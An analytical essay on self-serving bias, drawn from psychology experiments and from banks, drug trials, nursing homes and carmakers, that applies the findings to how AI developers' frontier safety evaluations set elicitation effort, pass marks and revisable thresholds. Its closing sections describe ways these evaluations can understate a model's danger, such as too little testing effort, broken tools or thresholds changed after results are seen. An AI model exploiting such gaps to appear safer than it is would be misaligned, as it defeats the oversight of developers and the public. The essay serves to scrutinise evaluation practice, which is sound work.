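
In 1999 the psychologist Justin Kruger showed that people often underrate themselves. He asked students what percentage of their classmates they were better than at eight activities. The average true answer has to be about 50, so a higher average means that the group overrates itself and a lower one means that it underrates itself. On average, the students put themselves at 65 for driving and 64 for riding a bicycle, but at 28 for chess, 27 for juggling and 25 for computer programming.

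In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022), Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman repeated Kruger's study with 756 Americans and found the same pattern. They also gave some people easier or harder versions of each activity, such as juggling two balls or four. People rated themselves above average on the easy versions and below average on the hard ones. Zell and colleagues found the same reversal in seven samples that included both kinds of ability, with an effect of 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones. Kruger explains this by saying that people think mainly about their own skill and forget that others find juggling hard too.

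People can overestimate how well they did on a hard task and still underrate themselves relative to others. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes between these two kinds of error. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for accurate estimates. On the hard quizzes, they got 0.71 questions right on average but thought they had got 1.50, yet they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

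Moore and Healy show that both errors can arise without any wish to look good. Before a quiz, people have some expectation of the score. Afterwards they have an impression of how they did, which is informative but imperfect, so a sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimate = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × impression

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 but finds the quiz very hard. Her impression is that she got 1, and she did. If *w* is 0.2, she will estimate her score at 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is too high. Her experience is a less reliable guide to other people's scores, so for them *w* might be 0.5, which gives an estimate of 3. If everyone got 1, she has overestimated her own score and still wrongly believes that she did worse than the others.

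People deciding whether their work is good enough have to judge it against a fixed standard, so a modest view of how they compare with others does little to keep them from overrating it. On hard tasks, they may well overestimate how much they got right. Practice may not help either, since Moore and Healy's participants saw their true scores after every quiz and showed no steady improvement over the 18 rounds.

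People are also too certain of what they believe. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right answer to a factual question, the range contains it less than half the time. This kind of overconfidence seldom turns into underconfidence, however easy or hard the task is.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In another 1999 paper, Kruger and Dunning reported that the worst performers overrate themselves most. Their explanation, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, is that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether you have done it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will make mistakes and not notice them.

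Part of the pattern would appear even if bad performers were no worse at judging themselves than good performers. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses they beat 60% of the others. People in the bottom quarter actually beat about 12.5% on average, so they overrate themselves by 47.5 points. People in the top quarter beat about 87.5%, so they underrate themselves by 27.5 points. The worst performers show the largest error, even though everyone made the same guess.

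Real self-ratings do contain some information, but their correlation with performance is only .29, so they remain much closer together than real performances are. Luck adds to the problem because the lowest scorers on any one test include some people who had a bad day, and their self-ratings may have been about right for their usual ability. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by using one test to sort people into groups and a different one to check their self-ratings.

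Kruger and Dunning's explanation may still be right. Zell and Krizan accept that a lack of competence makes self-assessment worse, and people plausibly miss errors they don't know how to recognise. But a graph in which the worst performers overrate themselves most is poor evidence for the explanation, because statistical effects alone would produce much the same graph.

### How strong the evidence is for each condition

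| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | More inflation | Strong: inflation shrank or vanished when experimenters made the criteria clearer |
| Subjective scoring by others | Self-ratings match performance less well; effect on inflation unclear | Weak: errors by the scorers could explain it |
| Little experience or knowledge of the subject | More inflation | Moderate: a large review of students, but with very mixed results |
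| Complex task | Self-ratings match performance less well; effect on inflation unclear | Weak: two meta-analyses |
| Threat to self-image | More self-serving explanations; probably more inflated ratings | Fairly strong for explanations, weak for ratings |
| Trait that people consider important | More inflation | Moderate |
| Payment for accuracy | Does not remove inflation | Moderate: several experiments agree |
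| Overconfident peers | More inflation | Moderate: six studies by one team |
| Hard task, judging one's own score | Overestimation | Moderate to strong: a controlled experiment and many earlier studies |
| Hard task, comparing oneself with others | Underrating | Strong: a large replication and a meta-analysis agree |
| Poor performance | More overestimation | Strong for the pattern, weak for lack of skill as its cause |

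## Whether experts with a duty to be impartial are still biased

Most people in the studies described so far were judging themselves, and nobody had asked them to be impartial. Safety testers are professionals, and their training and duty to report what they find might protect them from the bias. Researchers have tested this by putting people on one side of a dispute and asking them for an honest judgement. Experienced auditors and court experts, as well as students, usually favoured their own side. In one experiment, however, pressure from peers cancelled the effect.

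### The same file, read from two sides

The lawsuit experiments mentioned earlier come from a group around the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports one of them, in which 98 business students worked in pairs. The plaintiff, a motorcyclist, was suing a car driver for $100,000. The students knew their side before they read the 27-page file, and they earned money or points towards a course grade for guessing the judge's award accurately. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

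In the 26 pairs who received no advice about bias, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap of about 70% of the real award. Across all 49 pairs, guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who didn't.

The students probably believed their guesses, because anyone who inflated a guess on purpose would have given up the reward and gained nothing. But the rewards were small. In an earlier version of the experiment, the bonus was $1 for a guess within $5,000 of the award (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

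The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the earlier version, in which some people learned their side only after reading the file. People who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses explain the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, partly because people's tendency to give more weight to arguments for their own side fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

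Some evidence also comes from experienced negotiators. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found self-serving views of what was fair. The researchers asked each side which groups it considered a relevant comparison. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered strategically.

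### Private judgements paid for accuracy

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people both what they reported and what they believed, so that the two could be separated. They recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller were negotiating over a fictional company, and all four read the same information about it. The buyer and seller each put a value on the company. Their agents then endorsed the figures or suggested changes, in reports that both sides saw.

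Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the one given by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

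How agents were paid made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some received a flat $9, while others earned more if their client got a good price, or hoped the client would reward them with up to $10 of future business. In a follow-up with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9. Some never met their client, and others spent a few minutes getting to know them first. The two sides' private valuations again differed ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and personal contact made no significant difference. Having a side seems to have been enough to bias the agents' valuations.

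The first of these experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, because it had 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of side and payment.

### Why private agreement suggests sincerity

People who misreport on purpose should give the figure they believe when they are paid for accuracy and their client will never see the answer. A gap caused by deliberate exaggeration should therefore mostly disappear in those private answers.

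The two sides' agents also disagreed in private. In the experiment on pay, their public advice differed by $7.4 million on the most a buyer should pay and by $6.8 million on the least a seller should accept, while their private valuations differed by $7.8 million. In the follow-up, the public gaps were $9.2 million and $5.6 million, respectively, and the private gap was $5.2 million. Some of the public advice in the follow-up may have been for show, but a large part of the difference remained in private.

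Agents could also double their reward by betting that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. In the follow-up, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of the valuations were that close. Agents who knew their figure was false would have had no reason to bet on it.

The agents always gave their public advice first, so they may simply have wanted their private answers to match. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman accept this possibility, but reply that people often bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public, and that working professionals would probably feel more pressure to be consistent. The lawsuit experiments help answer this objection, because those students made their guesses before they had argued for anything.

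The agents were partly aware of their bias. Asked how much their role had biased their private valuation, they answered 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by only $0.13 million, when their valuation was $4.2 million below the professors'. Babcock and colleagues report that warning people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents and thought they were immune themselves.

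### Auditors and forensic experts

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, who had five years of experience on average. Each auditor judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports retailer sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime, and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

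Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, close to the gap between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings. When the auditors worked out their own figures for the same cases, the difference went in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This experiment is probably the source of the earlier claim that auditors were 30% more likely to approve a client's figures.

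The auditors had good reasons to be strict, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed. They still favoured the company, although the client was imaginary and nobody asked them to justify their answers. But nobody paid them for accuracy or asked for a separate private opinion, so some may have given the answer they thought the role called for. The cases also had no agreed solution, so it is unclear whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's auditors too harsh.

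Court experts are a useful comparison because they often score cases with standard instruments, as a safety tester might use a scoring guide. But real trials are a poor place to look for bias because lawyers seek experts who are likely to support their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. The two sides' experts would therefore disagree even if being hired had no effect on them.

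Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored each offender on two widely used measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effect sizes of up to 0.85. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the difference can't be explained by experts choosing their side or lawyers choosing their experts.

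The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see themselves as biased.

This is probably the best evidence that professional training and a standard scoring system don't remove the bias. It may overstate the problem for safety testing, though, because courts have two opposing sides, and an expert may expect the other side to correct any slant. A developer's testers often have no opponent, which could make them more careful but also leaves nobody to correct them.

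### Moral seduction

All these experiments were brief, while a professional may work for the same client or employer for years. Moore and colleagues, in their 2006 article on auditors, use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure that most professionals do not notice. They give the example of an auditor who makes a series of small concessions:

- In the first year, the auditor lets the client keep an accounting practice that is only just acceptable.
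- In the second year, the client goes slightly too far. An objection would cast doubt on the previous year's decision, so the auditor ignores it.
- In the third year, the auditor approves a clear breach of the rules to avoid admitting two earlier mistakes, and hopes that the client will fix it before the next audit.
- By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done.

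At each step, the auditor can admit the problem and take a sure loss, or gamble that nobody will find out. People facing such a choice tend to gamble, even when they could lose more that way. In this account, unnoticed bias develops into strategic misreporting, and an auditor who was sincere at first ends up taking part in a cover-up.

Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. Their evidence is indirect. They cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they worked with a client, but this could also happen because auditors grow friendly with clients or stop checking familiar accounts carefully.

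Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, suggest another reason why good intentions may fail. They argue that self-interest affects people automatically, while professional duty usually takes deliberate thought, so self-interest should be harder to resist when people are busy. In one experiment they cite, people trying to remember seven digits chose cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering two. Choosing a snack is very different from auditing, but if the argument is right, a tester who has to finish a report just before a launch would be more at risk of bias than one with time to think.

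Safety testers are under less pressure than auditors to stick to their earlier verdicts. A new model may be more capable than the previous one, so a tester can say that it crosses a threshold without admitting a past mistake. This is harder when the models are as similar as Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, because a stricter verdict on the second would cast doubt on the verdict on the first.

### When peers push the other way

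The main experiment on the other side, King's (2000) *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, is a direct reply to the argument that auditors cannot be independent. In it, 44 pairs of business students played a game for money. One player, the manager, chose a low, medium or high level of fraud. The other, the auditor, guessed the level, and the guess determined how thorough and expensive the audit would be. An auditor who trusted an honest manager could expect to earn about 22 units per round, but one who trusted a manager committing high fraud could expect to lose about 4. The auditors didn't find out what the managers had done until after 18 or 19 rounds.

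In some pairs, the manager could try to win the auditor's trust. The two played five "get acquainted" rounds, after which the auditor saw how the manager had behaved, and the manager could send messages promising low fraud. King also formed some of the auditors into a group. They wore name tags, chose a team name and worked together on a quiz. They knew that whoever ended up with the highest damages would have their name posted on a board, but the payments stayed the same.

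| Setting | Auditor trusts the manager | Manager chooses low fraud | Manager chooses high fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Contact with manager | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Auditors' group | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 25% | 51% |

King counts any trust above the first setting's 42% as bias. By that measure, contact with the manager created a bias and the group removed it, since trust with the group was 48%, which is not significantly different from 42%.

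But the group doesn't seem to have made the auditors better judges. Those who had both a group and contact with the manager still trusted managers far more often than the managers deserved. Those who had only the group were too suspicious, guessing high fraud in 49% of rounds although managers chose it in only 34%. The group seems to have made auditors more cautious in general, which happened to offset the effect of the managers' promises. King also introduced group membership and the threat of public embarrassment together, so it is unclear which one the auditors responded to.

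The statistics are also less solid than they look. King's main tests treat about 200 choices in each setting as separate observations, although only 11 pairs made them. He reports the same pattern when each player counts once, but with lower statistical significance.

Even so, the experiment is a fair challenge to the claim that the bias is unavoidable. A safety team whose members would be ashamed to miss a danger might resist pressure to approve a launch. But if a tester's closest colleagues built the model, the same wish to fit in would push the tester towards approval.

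### Students and small stakes

None of these experiments gave experienced professionals, such as the auditors and forensic experts, real rewards for accuracy. The participants paid for accuracy were mostly students or members of the public, and the sums were small.

Larger rewards might have made people more careful. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman say that perhaps the most serious limit of their experiments is that participants, unlike real auditors, faced no punishment for fraud. But participants also had little reason to be biased. The agents owed nothing to their clients, whom they had just met or never met, while a company's employee may have years of salary and friendships at stake. So it is hard to predict from the laboratory how large the bias would be at work. The evidence for its direction is stronger, because auditors, forensic experts and laypeople all leaned towards the side they were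 on.

King's result has the same limits. His groups consisted of students who had known each other for about half an hour, and a real profession might influence its members much more. It might also teach them that their clients are usually honest.

### Shares in the company and belief in its mission

These experiments did not involve AI developers' staff, so applying the results to safety testers is an inference. Testers who own shares in their employer gain if a launch goes well. Taking the shares away would probably not be enough to prevent bias, because agents on a flat fee were biased too. It might still help, since shares can be worth far more than the few dollars at stake in the laboratory, and the experiment on pay was too small to show that money doesn't matter.

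Belief in the company's mission may be harder to correct for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that people recognise money as an outside influence on their behaviour more easily than loyalty or social pressure. Suppose a tester believes the world will be safer if a careful company stays ahead of its competitors. She then has a reason to want a verdict that allows the launch, and that reason feels to her like a matter of conscience.

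Her concern about AI could also make her stricter. That may depend on whether she is more afraid of the model she is testing or of the one a competitor will release if her company waits. The experiments with agents can't show which fear would be stronger, because the agents had no cause beyond getting their client a good price.

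## What happens when organisations report on their own safety and quality

The experiments described so far tested individuals, but a developer's verdict comes from an organisation. Organisations might judge themselves more accurately than individuals do, because colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, or less accurately, because one department can leave out of the report a problem that another knows about. When outsiders in several industries compared firms' own figures with independent ones, the firms' figures were usually more favourable. Selective reporting and deliberate strategy often explain this gap at least as well as unnoticed bias does.

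### Banks that estimate the risk of their own loans

Regulators require banks to fund part of every loan with their shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under international rules called Basel II, which took effect in 2007, large banks could estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year using models they had built themselves and their supervisor had approved. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

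Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted this system. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank held two kinds of loan. It reported a default estimate for both, but only for one kind did the estimate determine how much capital it needed. The averages for 2008 to 2012 were:

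| Type of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The banks were too optimistic when a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly too pessimistic when it didn't. The recession can't explain this, because the estimates that determined capital were too low in all five years, including the recovery.

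The two kinds of loan might still have gone to different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate determined how much capital it had to hold. Both banks estimated the chance that the same firm would default within a year. The bank that stood to gain from a low estimate gave one 22 to 29% lower than the other bank's.

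The errors were largest among the loans that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest default estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. Accurate estimates would have required them to hold about €6.10 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, instead of €1.90. Across all the loans whose estimates determined capital, Behn and colleagues calculate a shortfall of €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks were required to hold against the unsecured part.

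American data show a similar pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied large loans made jointly by several banks, which let them compare up to 15 banks' risk estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, reported lower risk. Their estimates were up to one percentage point below those of banks with plenty of capital, when the average estimate was about 2.5%. Plosser and Santos compared the banks only with each other, so their results don't show whose estimates were right.

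### Whether the banks knew

Some evidence suggests that the German banks knew about the risk. They charged higher interest on loans whose risk estimates determined capital requirements (8.8% on average, against 7.9% for other loans), even though they reported these loans as safer. The difference also held when two banks lent to the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks were aware of the risk and used their freedom under the rules to hold less capital, but don't accuse the banks of fraud.

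A less damning explanation is that the rules changed which loans the banks made. Suppose three banks put a firm's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the customer. If this happens often, every bank ends up with the borrowers whose risk it has underestimated, even if its model is right on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but a bank that sincerely thought a borrower was unusually safe would have little reason to charge it more.

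They also found that banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a group of loans moved to the new system. Supervisors could easily have spotted a sudden cut. The underestimates were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. With a new loan, a bank could leave out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about the firm's managers.

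The interest rates are good evidence that someone at the bank understood the risk, but different people may have set the rates and estimated the default risk. An organisation can therefore report something inconsistent with its own prices without any employee lying. Behn and colleagues also had to infer the rates from repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the loans.

Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low estimates of risk remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't be explained entirely by some banks always being more relaxed about risk. The link was weaker for borrowers listed on the stock market, about which there is more public information. That fits the finding that vague criteria inflate self-ratings, but it also fits deliberate misreporting, which is easier to expose when the facts are public.

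The two studies differ on where the distortion is greatest. Behn and colleagues found it mainly among the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it more among risky ones, and argue that banks need a bigger change there to save the same amount. Both teams count their result as evidence that banks respond to incentives. Neither result tests that explanation well, because it fits opposite findings, so the comparisons of the same borrower are more convincing.

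### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Companies fund about 70% of clinical trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a conclusion that favoured it. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, although only six papers had examined this. This mismatch is similar to the difference between an AI developer's evaluation scores and its safety verdict.

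Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard measures of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only a trial's methods would therefore have missed the problem.

These averages don't prove that sponsorship changes results, since companies may pay for trials of better drugs or choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, therefore compared trials that tested the same two treatments but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

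Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug's advantage over the other treatments in its trial was larger when its manufacturer was involved. The increase was equal to 49% of the average advantage. For example, when the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored the trial, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo. In other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%. The drug's advantage was therefore 14 percentage points larger in the sponsored trials (16 points rather than two).

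Selective publication probably explains most of the sponsorship effect. Companies were much more likely to publish a trial when their drug did well, and the link between results and publication was weaker for drugs without a sponsor. To estimate how much this mattered, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them. If the data include only one in four of the trials carried out, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished trials Oostrom could find, selective publication would explain about 90% of the effect. On a milder assumption, it would explain about half. Measurable differences in trial design, such as dose and length, explained about 4%. All these estimates are very uncertain.

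So each trial may have been honest while the published record as a whole was misleading. The data can't show why companies held back their bad results. Some may have withheld them deliberately. Others may have looked for faults in a disappointing trial, found some, and sincerely decided it wasn't worth publishing, without checking successful trials as closely.

The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed at around the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. The problem may persist. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, in which industry-sponsored trials still typically favoured the sponsor. That study did not compare the same drugs under different sponsors,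 and its researchers say it doesn't necessarily prove bias.

Nearly all this evidence is about whether drugs work. For harmful side effects, which are closer to what a safety evaluation looks for, Cochrane had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

### Nursing homes and cars

The American government publishes star ratings to help people choose a nursing home. Inspectors provide one part of the rating, but the homes report much of the information about residents' health. Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues at the University of Chicago checked these reports in 2020 against bills that hospitals had sent to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They identified about 150,000 falls that caused a major injury, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

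Hospital bills can show that a nursing home failed to report a fall, but not why. The home benefits from leaving falls out, so some of the omissions may be deliberate. But a nurse who forgets to fill in a form also makes the home look safer, just as a broken tool can make an AI model look safer.

Carmakers carry out many official emissions and fuel tests themselves, or pay a testing company to do so, under rules that governments write. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the deception by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. This was a clear case of deliberate deception rather than self-serving bias, because such software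 has to be written on purpose.

European fuel tests were misleading in a less obvious way. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' fuel records. Cars sold in 2001 used less than 10% more fuel on the road than in the official test, but by 2015 the gap had grown to around 40%. Differences between laboratory tests and real driving could explain a constant gap. But the official test changed little over this period, so most of the growth probably came from carmakers learning to do well on it. For example, they could prepare test cars to reduce drag, often without breaking the rules. Preparing cars this way is strategic but not necessarily misreporting, because the cars did achieve the official figures under test conditions.

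### Letters to shareholders

Companies also explain their results the way people do. In 1983 James Bettman and Barton Weitz analysed 181 letters to shareholders from annual reports. Managers blamed outside causes for bad results more often than they credited outside causes for good ones. That looks like self-serving bias in the narrow sense, but the managers were writing for investors and had an obvious reason to flatter themselves.

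A year later, Gerald Salancik and James Meindl found a different pattern in companies with erratic results, whose managers were more willing to take responsibility for bad years as well as good ones. Salancik and Meindl thought these managers wanted to seem in control, which suggests that managers choose explanations partly for their effect on readers. Like the studies of athletes, this research examines explanations, not whether the reported results were accurate.

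### When self-reports are accurate

The German banks are also evidence that organisations can judge themselves well. Their risk estimates were close to the truth or slightly cautious when the estimates did not determine how much capital they had to hold. Even for loans where the estimates did, the best-capitalised quarter of banks did not underestimate risk. The banks had the skill to estimate risk, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the errors elsewhere.

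Some companies report their own offences. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that check themselves regularly, promptly report any violation they find, and correct it. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported their own violations went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance. The EPA inspected these companies less often, which Toffel and Short think the improvement justified.

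They explain the result by arguing that admitting a violation is a more believable sign of good intentions than adopting a code of conduct. Any company can adopt a code, but admitting a violation invites attention from the regulator, which a company with worse problems to hide may not want to risk.

In a 2008 draft, however, Toffel and Short found the improvement only at sites that already had clean records. They measured improvement by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, which the companies themselves report. They noted that most earlier studies had found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement. *Big field, small potatoes* found that the violations companies confessed to were typically minor, and were more likely than those found by EPA inspectors to concern paperwork rather than emissions. Short's later work, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's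 *Virtue or Else*, suggests that promises to self-regulate work better when regulators watch companies than when they threaten them.

By Toffel and Short's reasoning, Anthropic's decision to publish faults in its models' behaviour is a good sign, because doing so put the company at a disadvantage. But the companies that reported themselves to the EPA mostly disclosed minor violations, so such openness doesn't prove that a company would be as frank about a result that could stop a launch.

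### How close these cases are to AI

The comparison with AI developers depends on who writes the test, how a bad result affects the organisation, how soon the truth becomes known and whether an outsider can repeat the test.

| | Who writes the test | Cost of a bad result | When the truth comes out | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | The bank, with a supervisor's approval | More capital | Within a year, for thousands of loans | Partly: other banks rate the same borrowers |
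| Drug trials | Usually the company, using standard measures | Lost sales or no approval | Over years, through more trials | Yes, but at great expense |
| Nursing homes | The government | Fewer stars, perhaps fewer residents | When someone checks hospital records | Yes, for serious injuries |
| Cars | The government | Redesign, fines or lost sales | When someone measures a car on the road | Yes, fairly cheaply |
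| AI developers | Usually the developer | More safeguards, delay or no release | Perhaps never | Some tests, usually after release |

Nursing homes and carmakers are the least similar to AI developers, because they report on tests that someone else designed. Banks are more similar because they build their own risk models, much as developers choose their own tests. A bad result makes a bank's business more expensive without necessarily stopping it. Similarly, a developer whose model crosses a threshold would usually have to add safeguards rather than abandon the model.

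But banks gain a little from every small reduction in a risk estimate, whereas a developer gains mainly when an AI model is close to a threshold. If developers have the same tendency, it should be strongest in borderline verdicts such as the one on CB-2, and might not appear for AI models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Banks also send their estimates to a supervisor in confidence, while developers publish at least part of their evidence. Publication might make developers more careful, although the German supervisors could reject a bank's risk model and still missed the problem. They had hundreds of risk models to check and could not see the interest rates.

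Drug trials are a better guide to how a company turns evidence into a published conclusion. A drug company, like a developer, can run several studies, decide which to publish and write the interpretation itself. It can also lose the whole product if the result is bad. The main difference is that a drug company has to make its product work to get a good result, while a developer wants a low score on danger and can get one by not testing very hard.

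Banks are therefore probably the closest match for how developers produce their scores, and drug trials for how developers write and publish their verdicts. Neither is a good guide to how soon errors in a developer's evaluations would be discovered. Behn and colleagues could show that 1.8% was too low because they had almost 238,000 yearly records of loans and knew which borrowers had defaulted. They could not have shown this from a single loan, and a developer releases only a few major models a year.

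## How much room for judgement a developer's safety evaluation leaves

People inflate their ratings of themselves most when the criteria are vague, and German banks underestimated risk only where a low estimate saved them capital. Whether a developer's verdicts could be biased in the same way depends partly on how much it decides before it sees the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all decide in advance which dangers to test for and set some pass marks. But all three leave the verdict to the judgement of people inside the company rather than to a score.

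The rules are in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but was still applying it in September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

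### Choosing the tests and how hard to try

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every new frontier model before release. It does more demanding work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, only if the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, wants more evidence. Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first public release. For later versions, it first judges whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment, so a series of small improvements could go without one.

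Anthropic used to settle more of its evaluation rules in advance. Its 2023 policy relied on tests specified beforehand, devoted a fixed 1% of computing power to elicitation, and required a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped all three rules in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold requires, that methods go out of date, and that the science was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. These are good reasons, but the change also made it easier to choose tests and methods after seeing how a model performs.

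OpenAI has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Its testers should use the model's most powerful settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI also treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to elicit more capability from the model. Google DeepMind aims for "appropriate" tools and computing time, and Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is dangerous. None of the frameworks specifies a number of attempts or hours. Anthropic ran its RNA test with two very different time limits, and either would have complied with its policy.

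### Pass marks and unclear results

OpenAI sets in advance what it calls indicative thresholds for its automated tests. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't dangerous and stop there. If the model scores above them, the group can accept the result or ask for more evidence. The group can therefore stop at a reassuring score but keep looking after an alarming one, which resembles the double standard for welcome and unwelcome evidence that Gilovich described.

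There is a good reason to treat the two results differently. Some tests are much easier than a real attack, so a model that fails them probably can't carry out the attack, while a model that passes them still might not be able to. But this reasoning holds only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to pass. If a model scores low because it had too little time or a broken tool, the score doesn't show that the model is incapable of the attack, and these rules don't require anyone to investigate further.

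Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that models are meant to reach before they become dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it concludes that the model is still far away, it may change the threshold, so a result that counted as a warning for one model may not count for the next. The change is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but the people who decide whether it was too low already know that the model has reached it.

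Anthropic's most quantitative threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and says the threshold has been hard to define precisely. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same.

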